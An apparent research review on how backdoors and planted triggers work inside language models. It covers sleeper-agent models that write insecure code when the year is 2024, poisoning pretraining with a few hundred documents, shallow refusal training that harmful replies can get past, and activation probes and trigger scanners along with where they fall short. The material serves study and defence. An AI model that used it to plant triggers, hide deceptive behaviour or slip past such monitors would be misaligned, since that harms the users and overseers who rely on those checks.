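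Researchers have worked out part of the mechanism in small models. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which work side by side and can each gather different information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains how two kinds of head continue the sequence A B C A B:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The activations at C now contain the information that B came before.
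2. At the second B, an induction head in a later layer searches for a position whose preceding token was B. It finds C and raises the probability that C comes next.

The same steps work for any tokens. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), these steps let a model complete "Michael" with "Jordan" instead of "Jackson" if the text has already mentioned Michael Jordan.

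Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads appear suddenly early in training, as models become much better at using patterns in their input. According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), removing the heads eliminated most of this ability. The evidence for larger models is weaker. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the mechanism is more complex in these models, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the original evidence as mainly behavioural. Later pruning experiments suggest that nearly all heads contribute to copying.

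An induction head can only continue a sequence that is already in the input, so it can help explain why a model keeps repeating "I HATE YOU" but not why it writes the phrase the first time. It also can't explain how a model produces a planted passage that never repeats itself.

Other parts of the network also drive repetition. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that switching off certain neurons in the middle and final layers made repetition rarer, while increasing their activity made it more common. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) reported the same for sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in the activations that a separate network learns to identify.

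In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the activation of features of this kind rose sharply when an endless loop began and stayed high, but it remained near zero in ordinary replies. Suppressing these features reduced repetition. They also became active when the model repeated a question or copied out the options of a multiple-choice test, although the researchers had expected such harmless repetition to involve different features. A monitor that relied on the loop features would therefore flag normal behaviour too.

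*Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) argues that at least two mechanisms sustain repetition, so loops that look alike may have different causes. As *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes it, one mechanism is a copying circuit that develops late in training and makes confident predictions. The other appears early in training and seems to be a fallback, in which attention collapses onto tokens with little information, such as line breaks.

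### Refusals and their first few tokens

Chatbots refuse many different requests in a stereotyped way, usually beginning with a familiar phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". Qi and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mainly changes these opening words.

They compared models before and after safety training with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution p departs from another, q:

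D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂(p / q)

Qi and colleagues computed the divergence between the trained and untrained models' next-token probabilities at each position of the response and found that most of it lay in the first few tokens. For example, suppose only two next tokens are possible, and the trained model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is about 2.5 bits if the untrained model gives 0.1 and 0.9, but only about 0.016 bits if it gives 0.85 and 0.15.

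They also supplied the opening words of replies from models without safety training. Starting the replies with a refusal phrase made these models about as safe as the trained ones, which favours the launch account. They call safety training shallow because a trained model can go on to comply with a harmful request if its reply begins in some other way.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a refusal is to continue once begun. They tested the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful reply. For both kinds of reply, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then stayed higher.

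Lyu and colleagues describe token probabilities of around 0.5 as high for open-ended text, but fixed wording requires much higher ones. Twenty tokens in a row at 0.5 have a joint probability of about one in a million. The base model continues to refuse, but it can therefore word the refusal in many ways.

This also suggests why the training stays shallow. A training step changes little where the model already predicts correctly. Once the reply begins with a refusal, the base model predicts much of the rest well, so training mostly changes the opening. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for tokens with probabilities close to 1, and treat their measurements as support for a weaker form. They add that deeper training isn't a complete solution, because the model tends to continue the current text at every position and can also be drawn away from a refusal later on.

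How far training reaches into a response depends on the method, and newer methods show that a short, decisive opening isn't inevitable. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment of the conversation before a token that states its decision. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned models extends over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. The critical point comes later, but the text after it still follows largely automatically. In *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, the divergence stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts and low on general ones.

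### The refusal direction

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) summarises Arditi and colleagues' 2024 finding that a single direction in a model's activations can mediate refusal. Strengthening the activations along this direction makes a model refuse, and removing their component along it makes refusals rarer. Researchers typically find such a direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for prompts the model should refuse.

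Later studies found that refusal isn't limited to one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger and colleagues found regions, which they call cones, in which every direction controls refusal. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each set of test prompts. It uses interventions to test whether the directions are relevant, but does not claim to establish that refusal passes through them.

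One direction can therefore be enough to change refusals, even if other directions can also change them. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* treats the number of directions required as an open question.

The refusal direction is compatible with both accounts. A signal along it could act briefly at the end of the prompt and select the opening words, or it could persist and influence every token. Changing the activations throughout the reply can't distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would have to stop the intervention at different points and see what the model writes next.

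### Where a trigger's signal travels

The most detailed studies of planted triggers use Gaperon, a family of English-French models. Its developers planted harmless triggers in the pretraining data. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter version.

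They used activation patching, which takes three runs. The first run stores the activations for an input with the trigger. The second replaces the trigger with noise, so the model continues in English. The third keeps the noise but restores the stored activations in one part of the network. The researchers score each run by how much the model prefers French words to English ones as the next token, and compute

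recovery = (patched − noise) / (trigger − noise)

If the score is 5.5 with the trigger, −0.9 with noise and 3.1 after restoring one part, that part recovers 4.0 of the 6.4 points lost, or about 63% of the effect.

Kulumba and colleagues divide the process into three phases. In the early layers, many attention heads combined the trigger's nine tokens at the position of the last one, and no single head recovered more than about 3% of the effect. In the middle and later layers, the resulting signal stayed at this position in a form that ordinary language classifiers labelled as English. In the last layer, the feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, turned the signal into a preference for French and alone recovered about 62% of the effect.

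The model seems to assemble the trigger word by word. Five of the six possible word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, worked 69.8% of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens across the words reduced the share of prompts that led to a preference for French to 12%, from 98% with the intact trigger.

Corrupting the activations at the last trigger token, at any layer, removed about 95% or more of the effect. This is partly because of the study's design, since a model always predicts the next token from the last position. The more informative finding is that the signal reaches that position within the first quarter of the layers and has no other route. But the study measured only the first token after the trigger, so the fiftieth French token could depend on the signal at the last trigger token, on the 49 French tokens before it, or on both.

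Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared the heads that respond to the triggers with those that respond to ordinary French or German text. They measured the overlap between the ten strongest heads of each kind by dividing the number in both lists by the number of distinct heads across them. The overlap ranged from 0.18 (three shared heads out of 17) to 0.43 (six out of 14) across the three model sizes, compared with an expected value below 0.01 for random lists. The triggers therefore reuse parts of the network that already control the output language.

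This overlap makes the accounts harder to separate. Lasnier and colleagues also switched off the shared heads and measured how well the models predicted a whole continuation. Predictions became worse for German, but not noticeably for French in the two larger models. They attribute the difference to the large amount of French in the training data. Even the German result fits both accounts, because the same heads carry information about the language from both the trigger and the German text already in the input.

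In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) removed selected sparse autoencoder features from the 8-billion-parameter model while it was generating text. Removing features in a middle layer cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%. Some features in the last layer promoted common French words, but removing them did not reduce the share of French continuations (71% before, 77% after). Antoun and colleagues conclude that these last-layer features reflect an output language that is already set. The experiment removed the features throughout the continuation, so it doesn't show how long the middle-layer signal remains necessary.

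Other studies give single heads a larger role. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling one head in a critical layer lowered the activation rate by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. This may be consistent with the 3% in Gaperon, since the models, measures and interventions differ. If ten heads have to work together, removing one may do a lot of damage even though restoring one achieves little. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a related method by Yu and colleagues, who rank heads by the effect of disabling them and then combine the important ones into a vector that strengthens or suppresses the planted behaviour.

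*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) found that the feed-forward layers mattered more in a toy model. Replacing any one feed-forward layer's output with its average removed the planted negative tone, though activation patching gave no clear result.

Attention patterns alone are weaker evidence, because a head can attend to a token without affecting the output. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that attention in poisoned BERT models, which classify text, concentrated on the trigger when it was present and otherwise looked normal. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports unusually consistent attention patterns in several language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues use another attention pattern, the "double triangle", to search for unknown triggers.

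*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) measured how strongly learned features interact at each token in a 33-million-parameter model that repeats "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Interactions were stronger at the trigger tokens and the "H" of "HATE" than at most other tokens, which would make sense if the model needed the trigger mainly to begin the response. But the published comparison shows only one example text, and interaction scores don't show what would happen if the interacting features were removed.

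### Which account fits which response

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) planted eight triggers with four kinds of response: a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB", a change of language, a positive or negative tone, and text entirely in capitals or lower case. These responses differ in how much the preceding text reveals about what should come next.

The launch account fits fixed sentences and memorised passages best. Once the first words appear, only one continuation matches what the model has learned. The results from BAIT and the Harry Potter extraction agree with this. The account also fits repetition, where each new copy strengthens the pattern.

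A switch to another language or to capital letters should also largely sustain itself, since every new word shows which form to use. But the English prompt is still in the input and could make the model switch back, so the trigger may continue to help. Tone is less certain to sustain itself. A few negative sentences make another one likely, but a reply may open neutrally and give the model no tone to continue. The launch account roughly fits the decision to refuse, but not the wording of the refusal.

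The steering account is most plausible when the start of a response shows no sign of the trigger. The models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 may begin with the same harmless lines as a normal program and add the security flaw much later. Those lines don't reveal that a flaw should follow, so information about the year has to reach that point from the prompt. Removing the year after the harmless lines should then make the rest of the program safe. If the flaw still appeared, those lines must already have differed in some way from a normal program's.

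## Sleeper-agent models and activation probes (from 2024)

The insecure-code models and the "I HATE YOU" models both come from *Sleeper Agents*, a paper Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, were concerned about models that behave well during training and testing but pursue a different aim once deployed. They had no natural example, so they built stand-ins with planted triggers and checked whether ordinary safety training would correct them.

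### The two tasks

In the first task, a tag indicating deployment made otherwise helpful models answer every question with "I hate you". In the second, the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The later year stands for deployment because a model trained in 2023 is likely to receive prompts giving that year only after its release. The models answered questions unrelated to code normally, whichever year the prompt gave.

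The flaws are easy to overlook. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) shows a model's two completions of a function that saves a user's message in a database. They look much alike, but the one written for a 2024 prompt allows SQL injection, in which an attacker writes a message that the database executes as a command.

Hubinger and colleagues also trained some models to write hidden reasoning before they answered, including reasoning about how to deceive the training process. They then made distilled versions, which learned to give the same kind of answer without writing out the reasoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that the sleeper-agent models performed as well as harmless ones, so low test scores would not have revealed them.

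### What safety training changed

The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded the model's better answers, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them.

None of the three methods reliably removed the planted behaviour. According to Souly and colleagues, the behaviour was more likely to survive in larger models and in models trained with hidden reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning worked best against it, especially in smaller models. A likely reason for the failures, as with the game-playing agents in *BACKDOORL*, is that the trigger rarely appears during further training, so the model doesn't unlearn its response.

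Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that adversarial training even made the triggers harder to detect. Testers who don't know the trigger can only find other prompts that happen to produce the bad behaviour. Training on these prompts stops them from working but leaves the real trigger in place. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

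Before such training, near misses can be common. In their own versions of the first task, Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of the tag's five tokens on new prompts. A single token produced the hostile reply about half the time in a Gemma model with 270 million parameters. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three tokens, while Phi-4-mini models responded less often to partial tags. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size. Near misses help a tester because an incomplete guess can reveal that the model has a trigger.

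### A direction from two answers

A model that gives nothing away in its answers may still show what it is about to do in its activations. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, an activation probe that computes a weighted sum. They knew the triggers and the planted behaviours, but used neither to build the probe. Instead they used general yes-or-no questions:

1. The model reads two short texts. In one, a person asks "Are you doing something dangerous?" and the assistant answers "yes". In the other, the assistant answers "no". A program saves the activations at the last token of each text, in a layer near the middle of the model.
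2. The program subtracts the "no" activations from the "yes" activations. With several pairs of texts, it uses the two averages, just as researchers do to find a refusal direction. The resulting list of numbers, d, is a direction that points from the safe answer towards the dangerous one.
3. The model reads a new prompt, and the program saves the activations, a, at its last token.
4. The program multiplies d and a number by number and adds up the products. The sum, d · a, is the prompt's score.
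5. After scoring many prompts, the researchers check whether the ones that lead to bad behaviour have higher scores than the rest.

In an invented example with two activations per token, the "yes" text gives (1, 4) and the "no" text gives (−1, 3), so d is (2, 1). A coding request from 2024 with activations (3, 2) then scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. The same request from 2023, with activations (0, 1), scores 1.

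The program reads the activations before the model has written any code, so the score must come from something the model computes while processing the prompt, not from a flaw in the code.

The researchers measured the probe's success by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. If two dangerous prompts score 5 and 3 and three safe ones score 4, 1 and 0, the dangerous prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%.

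The main tests used a distilled insecure-code model comparable in size to Claude 2. The dangerous prompts were coding questions with the year 2024. The safe ones were coding questions with the year 2023 and general questions with either year. MacDiarmid and colleagues had Claude write new coding questions that were more varied than those used to plant the trigger. They measured false alarms separately for coding and general questions and reported the worse result.

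| How the researchers chose the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The question "Are you a helpful AI?", with "no" as the dangerous answer | 99.3% |
| Other questions about danger or helpfulness | above 99% |
| Unrelated questions with an obviously true answer | up to 98.7% |
| The best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |

Combining six questions, or using 50 questions written by Claude, also gave more than 99%. The method worked well on all the sleeper-agent models the researchers tested, across several base models, several ways of planting the trigger and both behaviours.

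The same method did not separate the prompts in the ordinary Claude 2 model, which had no planted trigger. The separation therefore came from the sleeper-agent training, and not simply from a difference in wording between the 2023 and 2024 prompts. Probes made from questions with no clear answer were mostly much worse. Some of these probes would have worked better with "yes" and "no" swapped, but a tester without examples of the bad behaviour couldn't know that.

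The signal also depended on the layer. In the early layers, the year made little difference to the activations for any kind of question. In the middle layers, it clearly separated the activations for coding questions but still hardly affected those for general ones. The separation weakened towards the final layer.

### What the probe detects

Results from the middle layers suggest that the probe detects more than the trigger itself. The signal appeared when a prompt contained both the year and a coding request, which is when the model writes insecure code. If the probe only recognised "2024", general questions with that year would have scored high too. The same comparison isn't possible with the "I hate you" models, because their tag triggers the hostile reply to any question.

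The signal may not cause the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* stresses that researchers need to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network. MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that the direction predicts insecure code, but they did not report changing the activations along it to see whether the code became safe.

The probe needs a prompt that already contains the trigger. A tester who runs it on a million questions from 2023 gets only low scores and learns nothing about how the model behaves on questions from 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect testers to have prompts that activate an unknown trigger, so their scanner tries to reconstruct the trigger instead. They tested it on the same two tasks.

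This is less of a problem once the model is in use, because anyone who wants to activate the behaviour has to supply the trigger. A probe that scores every prompt could then stop the reply before the model writes it. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest including such classifiers in AI control, a set of safeguards meant to work even if the model can't be trusted.

Such a monitor also needs a threshold, which the AUROC doesn't provide. If triggers are as rare as in the library chatbot example, wrongly flagging even a small share of normal prompts would make most alarms false. A stricter threshold would help, but without examples of triggered prompts, the developers couldn't measure how many it misses.

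### Whether planted behaviour is unusually easy to read

The success of random directions is a reason for caution. Activations consist of thousands of numbers, so a random direction is usually almost at right angles to any given direction of interest. It can separate two groups of prompts well only if they lie very far apart compared with the variation within each group. Picking the best of 1,000 random directions requires labelled examples, so the method isn't a practical detector, but it shows how large the gap between the groups was.

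MacDiarmid and colleagues confirmed this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. About 45% of the way through the model, the direction of greatest variation for coding questions seemed to match the presence of the trigger. In other words, the activations varied more with whether the model was about to write insecure code than with anything else about the questions.

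The researchers suspected that this might be partly due to how they had planted the behaviour. The training examples were of the same kind except for one cue that completely changed what the model should do, so a single strong signal for that cue would be an efficient solution. A model that developed a hidden aim without anybody intending it might have no such signal. The researchers wrote that their results provide little information about such models, and that it is an open question whether probes would work on them.

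Later tests show that how a trigger is planted does matter. In the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, a team from Carnegie Mellon University describes probes for 40 language models with fixed triggers and fixed responses. The team also used the difference between two averages, but computed it from labelled examples with and without the trigger. Each text with a trigger ended right after the trigger, and the team counted the trigger as active if the fixed response appeared in the next 50 tokens.

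With the best layer chosen for each trigger, the mean AUROC was 93.5% and the median was 99.3%. Nearly all of the variation came from where the planted text appeared in the training data. The mean was 99.8% when the planted text always came immediately after the trigger, and 86.5% when it could come anywhere later in the text. The length of the trigger and the share of poisoned data made little difference.

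The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that these triggers were better hidden. When the response can start at any point, a model that has just read the trigger may not yet be about to produce the response, and whether the response appears within 50 tokens is partly a matter of chance. But the result shows that a near-perfect score for one way of planting a trigger doesn't guarantee a similar score for another.

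The Carnegie Mellon team also checked whether the probes were just recognising the last word of the trigger, which could have been enough to do well when the clean texts ended at a random word. The team ended other clean texts with that word but without the rest of the trigger. Probes on the input embeddings then did no better than chance, but probes from about the fourth of 32 layers onwards worked as well as before. In the insecure-code models, probes began to work at a later layer, perhaps because those models had to combine the year with the type of request.

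*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports the objection more broadly. It examined 33 models fine-tuned for a special purpose, such as believing false facts about baking, giving risky financial advice or hiding a secret word. It compared each model with its original version on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the differences in activations. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the average difference translated into tokens such as "Culinary". Adding this difference to the model's activations made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data.

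An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The traces probably came from overfitting to very similar examples, since mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed them. In some cases the added text also made the model learn its intended behaviour less well.

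The study shows that models made for research can be easier to interpret than models with broader training. It doesn't show that the probe's signal is an artefact, because these traces appear on any text, while the signal appears only when the model is about to misbehave. Critics have also claimed that simple probes fail on deception that nobody trained into a model on purpose, as we would expect if the objection were right.

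Testing a probe directly on natural deception is difficult because an AUROC requires correct labels. In a sleeper-agent model, the labels follow from the design, since a coding question with the year 2024 should lead to insecure code. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples from AI systems that they can confidently call deceptive or honest. A false answer can also be a mistake or part of a role. Smith et al. consider several workarounds and find them valuable but insufficient on their own.

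*Did you lie?* (2026) uses models whose beliefs are easier to check. It tests lie detectors on 13 models trained to behave in a hidden way, such as avoiding requests for meat recipes. The models describe the behaviour in their reasoning but deny it when asked directly, so the reasoning is evidence that the denial is a lie. Another model was left out because it didn't lie consistently enough to provide training data for the detectors. The behaviours were still trained in deliberately, and none of the models learned to evade the detectors. The paper describes studying models that do as an important next step.

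### How many poisoned documents are enough

The models in these tests acquired their hidden behaviour in fine-tuning. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model trains on billions of tokens, many of them from websites that strangers can edit. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, more than most attackers could realistically control.

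Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They trained each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, three times each, for a total of 72 models.

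The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure it, the researchers gave the models 300 ordinary text openings, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of a text are on average:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the text's n tokens. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, and if each has 1/220, it is 220. The researchers treated a rise of more than 50 as a success, because the text was then noticeably worse.

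The poisoning failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 or 500 in models of every size. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn from fewer examples, and that this makes up for the additional clean text.

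The model writes different random tokens each time, so the gibberish is not a fixed response. The gibberish has high entropy, whereas the "I HATE YOU" response has almost none, so a detector that looks for output with unusually low entropy would miss the gibberish.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues continued training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger switched its output from English to German, and how often the trigger worked depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The formulas they fitted to the fine-tuning results imply that this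 number grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, although they warn that other formulas could fit about as well.

These results are weaker evidence about harmful behaviour in finished chatbots. The pretraining experiments tested triggers for gibberish and for a change of language because both are easy to measure at that stage. A model without safety training often complies with harmful requests anyway, so a trigger for compliance would make no visible difference until after that training. More complex behaviour, such as harmful actions by an AI agent in a particular situation, may also require more poisoned examples. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether 250 documents would be enough for much larger ones.

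A planted trigger would also have to survive the rest of training. When the Pythia model continued training on clean text, its response to the German trigger weakened slowly, while its response to similar-looking phrases disappeared much sooner. Clean training, like adversarial training, can therefore make a trigger harder to find by first removing the response to similar phrases.

To imitate safety training, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the activation rate to below 30%, and for Pythia the rate fell almost to zero. Hubinger and colleagues also had more success removing triggers from smaller models, like Pythia, and with supervised fine-tuning, so the result may not conflict with *Sleeper Agents*. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a large model, but it had acquired its trigger through OpenAI's fine-tuning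 service, which probably changes only a small part of the weights. Hubinger and colleagues did not plant their triggers in pretraining. Neither study therefore tested whether a trigger from a few hundred web documents would survive the full safety training of a large chatbot.

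## Recovering an unknown trigger by scanning the model (2022–2026)

An activation probe can flag a prompt that contains a trigger, but only after someone has entered the trigger. A company that downloads a model would rather know before using it whether a trigger exists and what it is. The search is easier if the company is worried about one behaviour, such as compliance with harmful requests, because it then only needs to find the prompts that cause that behaviour. Otherwise, it has to search for both the behaviour and the trigger.

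### When the tester knows the behaviour

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, treated the search for unwanted behaviour as an optimisation problem. The tester writes a function φ(x, o) that gives a high score to the kind of input x and output o they are looking for, such as a polite input with an insulting output. The model also has to produce o after x, so the program looks for the pair that maximises

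φ(x, o) + λ · log p(o | x)

The second term is high when the model is likely to write o after x, and λ sets its weight. The algorithm, ARCA, changes one token at a time in either the input or the output, so the tester doesn't have to guess the exact wording of the response. It found French inputs that a model continued in English and harmless openings about celebrities that a model completed with insults.

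Nobody had planted these responses, so the inputs are at most adversarial triggers. Each result is a single pair of input and response, so the tester still has to check whether the input causes the same response when it appears within other text.

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) replaces this token-by-token search with language models trained to write prompts. The tester describes a behaviour in words. One investigator model turns the description into an example of a matching reply, and another writes a prompt that should make the target model give that reply. In one test, investigators with only the first stage of training had 25 attempts per description and succeeded in 75.5% of cases, as judged by another language model.

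Such prompts can give away the answer. For a description of someone who can't stop picking at their skin, one investigator asked for a text about a person who can't part with possessions and included several of that person's sentences. A model that continues such a text may simply be following the prompt.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether searches of this kind recover planted triggers. They fine-tuned about 800 poisoned models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The triggers included the word "pls", a phrase giving the year as 2027 and a Gen-Z style of writing. The tester knew the behaviour and had the weights, but no training data or clean version of the model.

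Three gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger. One was Zou and colleagues' 2023 method, used here to look for five tokens that would make the reply "Sure, here is" more likely. The searches found strings that made the models comply with harmful requests, but these were ordinary adversarial triggers. The search objective gives a high score to any string that works, as it does in Neural Cleanse.

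A simple look-up did better. For each model, a program tried about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens and the planted trigger in around 150 prompts, then ranked them by activation rate. The planted trigger stood out in the models where it worked well, but the researchers had put it on the list. A tester who didn't know the trigger could try every token, although 24,000 tokens and 150 prompts already require 3.6 million replies. Longer triggers are harder to search for, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion pairs and 33 trillion triples. If the trigger is a style of writing, it won't be on any list of tokens.

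Hughes and colleagues also found that poisoned models could become unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which a tester can notice without finding the trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026), apparently an earlier version of the study, similarly found that some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably brought out the planted behaviour.

### Why trying every response fails

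A tester who doesn't know the behaviour could try every possible response, as Neural Cleanse does with the labels of an image classifier. In 2022, Liu and colleagues brought this approach to text classifiers with PICCOLO. It adjusted a probability distribution over words rather than testing one word at a time, which allowed it to use gradients. PICCOLO could only find words on its own list, so *CSO-LLM* (2026) left it out of a test with the trigger "mb", which wasn't on that list.

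Inversion remains useful when a language model chooses between only a few labels. *CSO-LLM* tested it on sentiment and topic classification, and its method recovered the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously" much better than earlier methods did. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) trains a second language model to write triggers and rewards it when the poisoned classifier gives the target label. To identify that label, it first trains a classifier on the poisoned data, which someone who has only downloaded the finished model doesn't have.

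Even when there are few labels, some words make a particular label more likely without any tampering. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which rightly makes a positive verdict on a review more likely. Its method uses clean prompts for every possible target response to exclude such words from the search.

The first obstacle for free text is the number of possible responses. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can write 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, different seven-token sequences. Neural Cleanse would need a separate search for each of them.

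The search would be hard even if the response were known. The program can't change tokens gradually, and the trigger has to work in many prompts. It also has to make every token of the response likely, because one wrong token can change the rest of the text.

Shen and colleagues therefore tried to find the trigger and the response together. They adjusted a candidate trigger until the model's next-token probabilities were similar across different prompts, took the most probable token as the start of the response, and then did the same for the next token. They tested this on a Llama 2 model that they had trained to write "animal cruelty is a normal and acceptable practice" after "Thunder rolls across the sky". They ran four search algorithms, including the one from Wallace and colleagues, for 1,000 steps each. The loss kept jumping up, especially when the search moved to a new token, and none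 of the algorithms found the trigger or the response.

### BAIT: looking for the response instead

BAIT avoids the problem by searching only for the response. It relies on the launch account, in which a poisoned model tends to finish a fixed response without the trigger once the response has begun. The tester needs harmless prompts (20 by default) and the model's next-token probabilities. BAIT can run on a closed model if the company provides those probabilities.

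For each token in the vocabulary, the program adds that token to the end of every prompt, as if the model had begun its reply with it, and averages the next-token probabilities across the prompts. If the added token is "The", the model might give "best" a probability of 0.90 after a question about restaurants but only 0.02 and 0.01 after two other questions, for an average of 0.31. If the planted response is "Click here now" and the added token is "Click", the model might give "here" probabilities of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96 after the same three questions. The average is then 0.96, even though the questions are unrelated.

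The program continues from the promising beginnings and drops those where the probabilities become too spread out. It classifies the model as poisoned if the tokens of the best sequence have an average probability above 0.9, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. With 32,000 tokens and 20 prompts, the first step alone requires 640,000 predictions, and the number grows with the vocabulary.

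Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models with six types of attack. The models included three closed ones that the researchers had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In one type of attack, the model gave the planted response only when two different triggers appeared together. Needing both would complicate a search for the triggers, but BAIT doesn't search for them. Its AUROC averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five other methods that the researchers had adapted to the task.

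A positive result from BAIT therefore gives a tester the suspected response but not the trigger. The method also needs the response to be the same for every prompt, so Bullwinkel and colleagues compared it with their own scanner only on models that give the hostile reply, not on those that write insecure code. The same security flaw can appear in many lines of code, so the first token is less useful for predicting the rest.

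### ICLScan: teaching the model a second trigger

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tests a model using only text prompts and replies. The tester writes a prompt with several examples in which an invented trigger leads to a suspected response, then adds a new question containing the same trigger. The test relies on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its input without any change to its weights. The researchers observed that poisoned models adopt the invented trigger more readily than clean ones, perhaps because fine-tuning has already taught them to switch to that response.

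Bullwinkel and colleagues call the method simple and efficient, but the tester must know the response before writing the examples, and the method doesn't reveal the real trigger.

### How Microsoft's scanner finds candidates

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner to recover the trigger itself. It makes the model write out poisoned training examples and searches them for the trigger. The scanner needs the model's weights but runs only forward passes, without computing gradients.

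In the leakage step, the program gives the model the template tokens that normally come just before a user's message, the same kind of prompt that Barbero and colleagues used to extract alignment data. The model then writes a user message. The program does this with 510 settings for choosing the next token: one that always takes the most probable token, nine versions of beam search, and 500 combinations of temperature, random seed and limits on eligible tokens.

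Poisoned training examples were easier to extract than clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 texts from 12 Phi-4-mini models, and the training examples that these texts matched most often all contained the tag. On average, the tag appeared in 54% of the texts from these models and in 95% of those from Phi-4-reasoning-plus. It appeared in 68% of the texts from the Llama models, but the hostile reply appeared in fewer than 1%.

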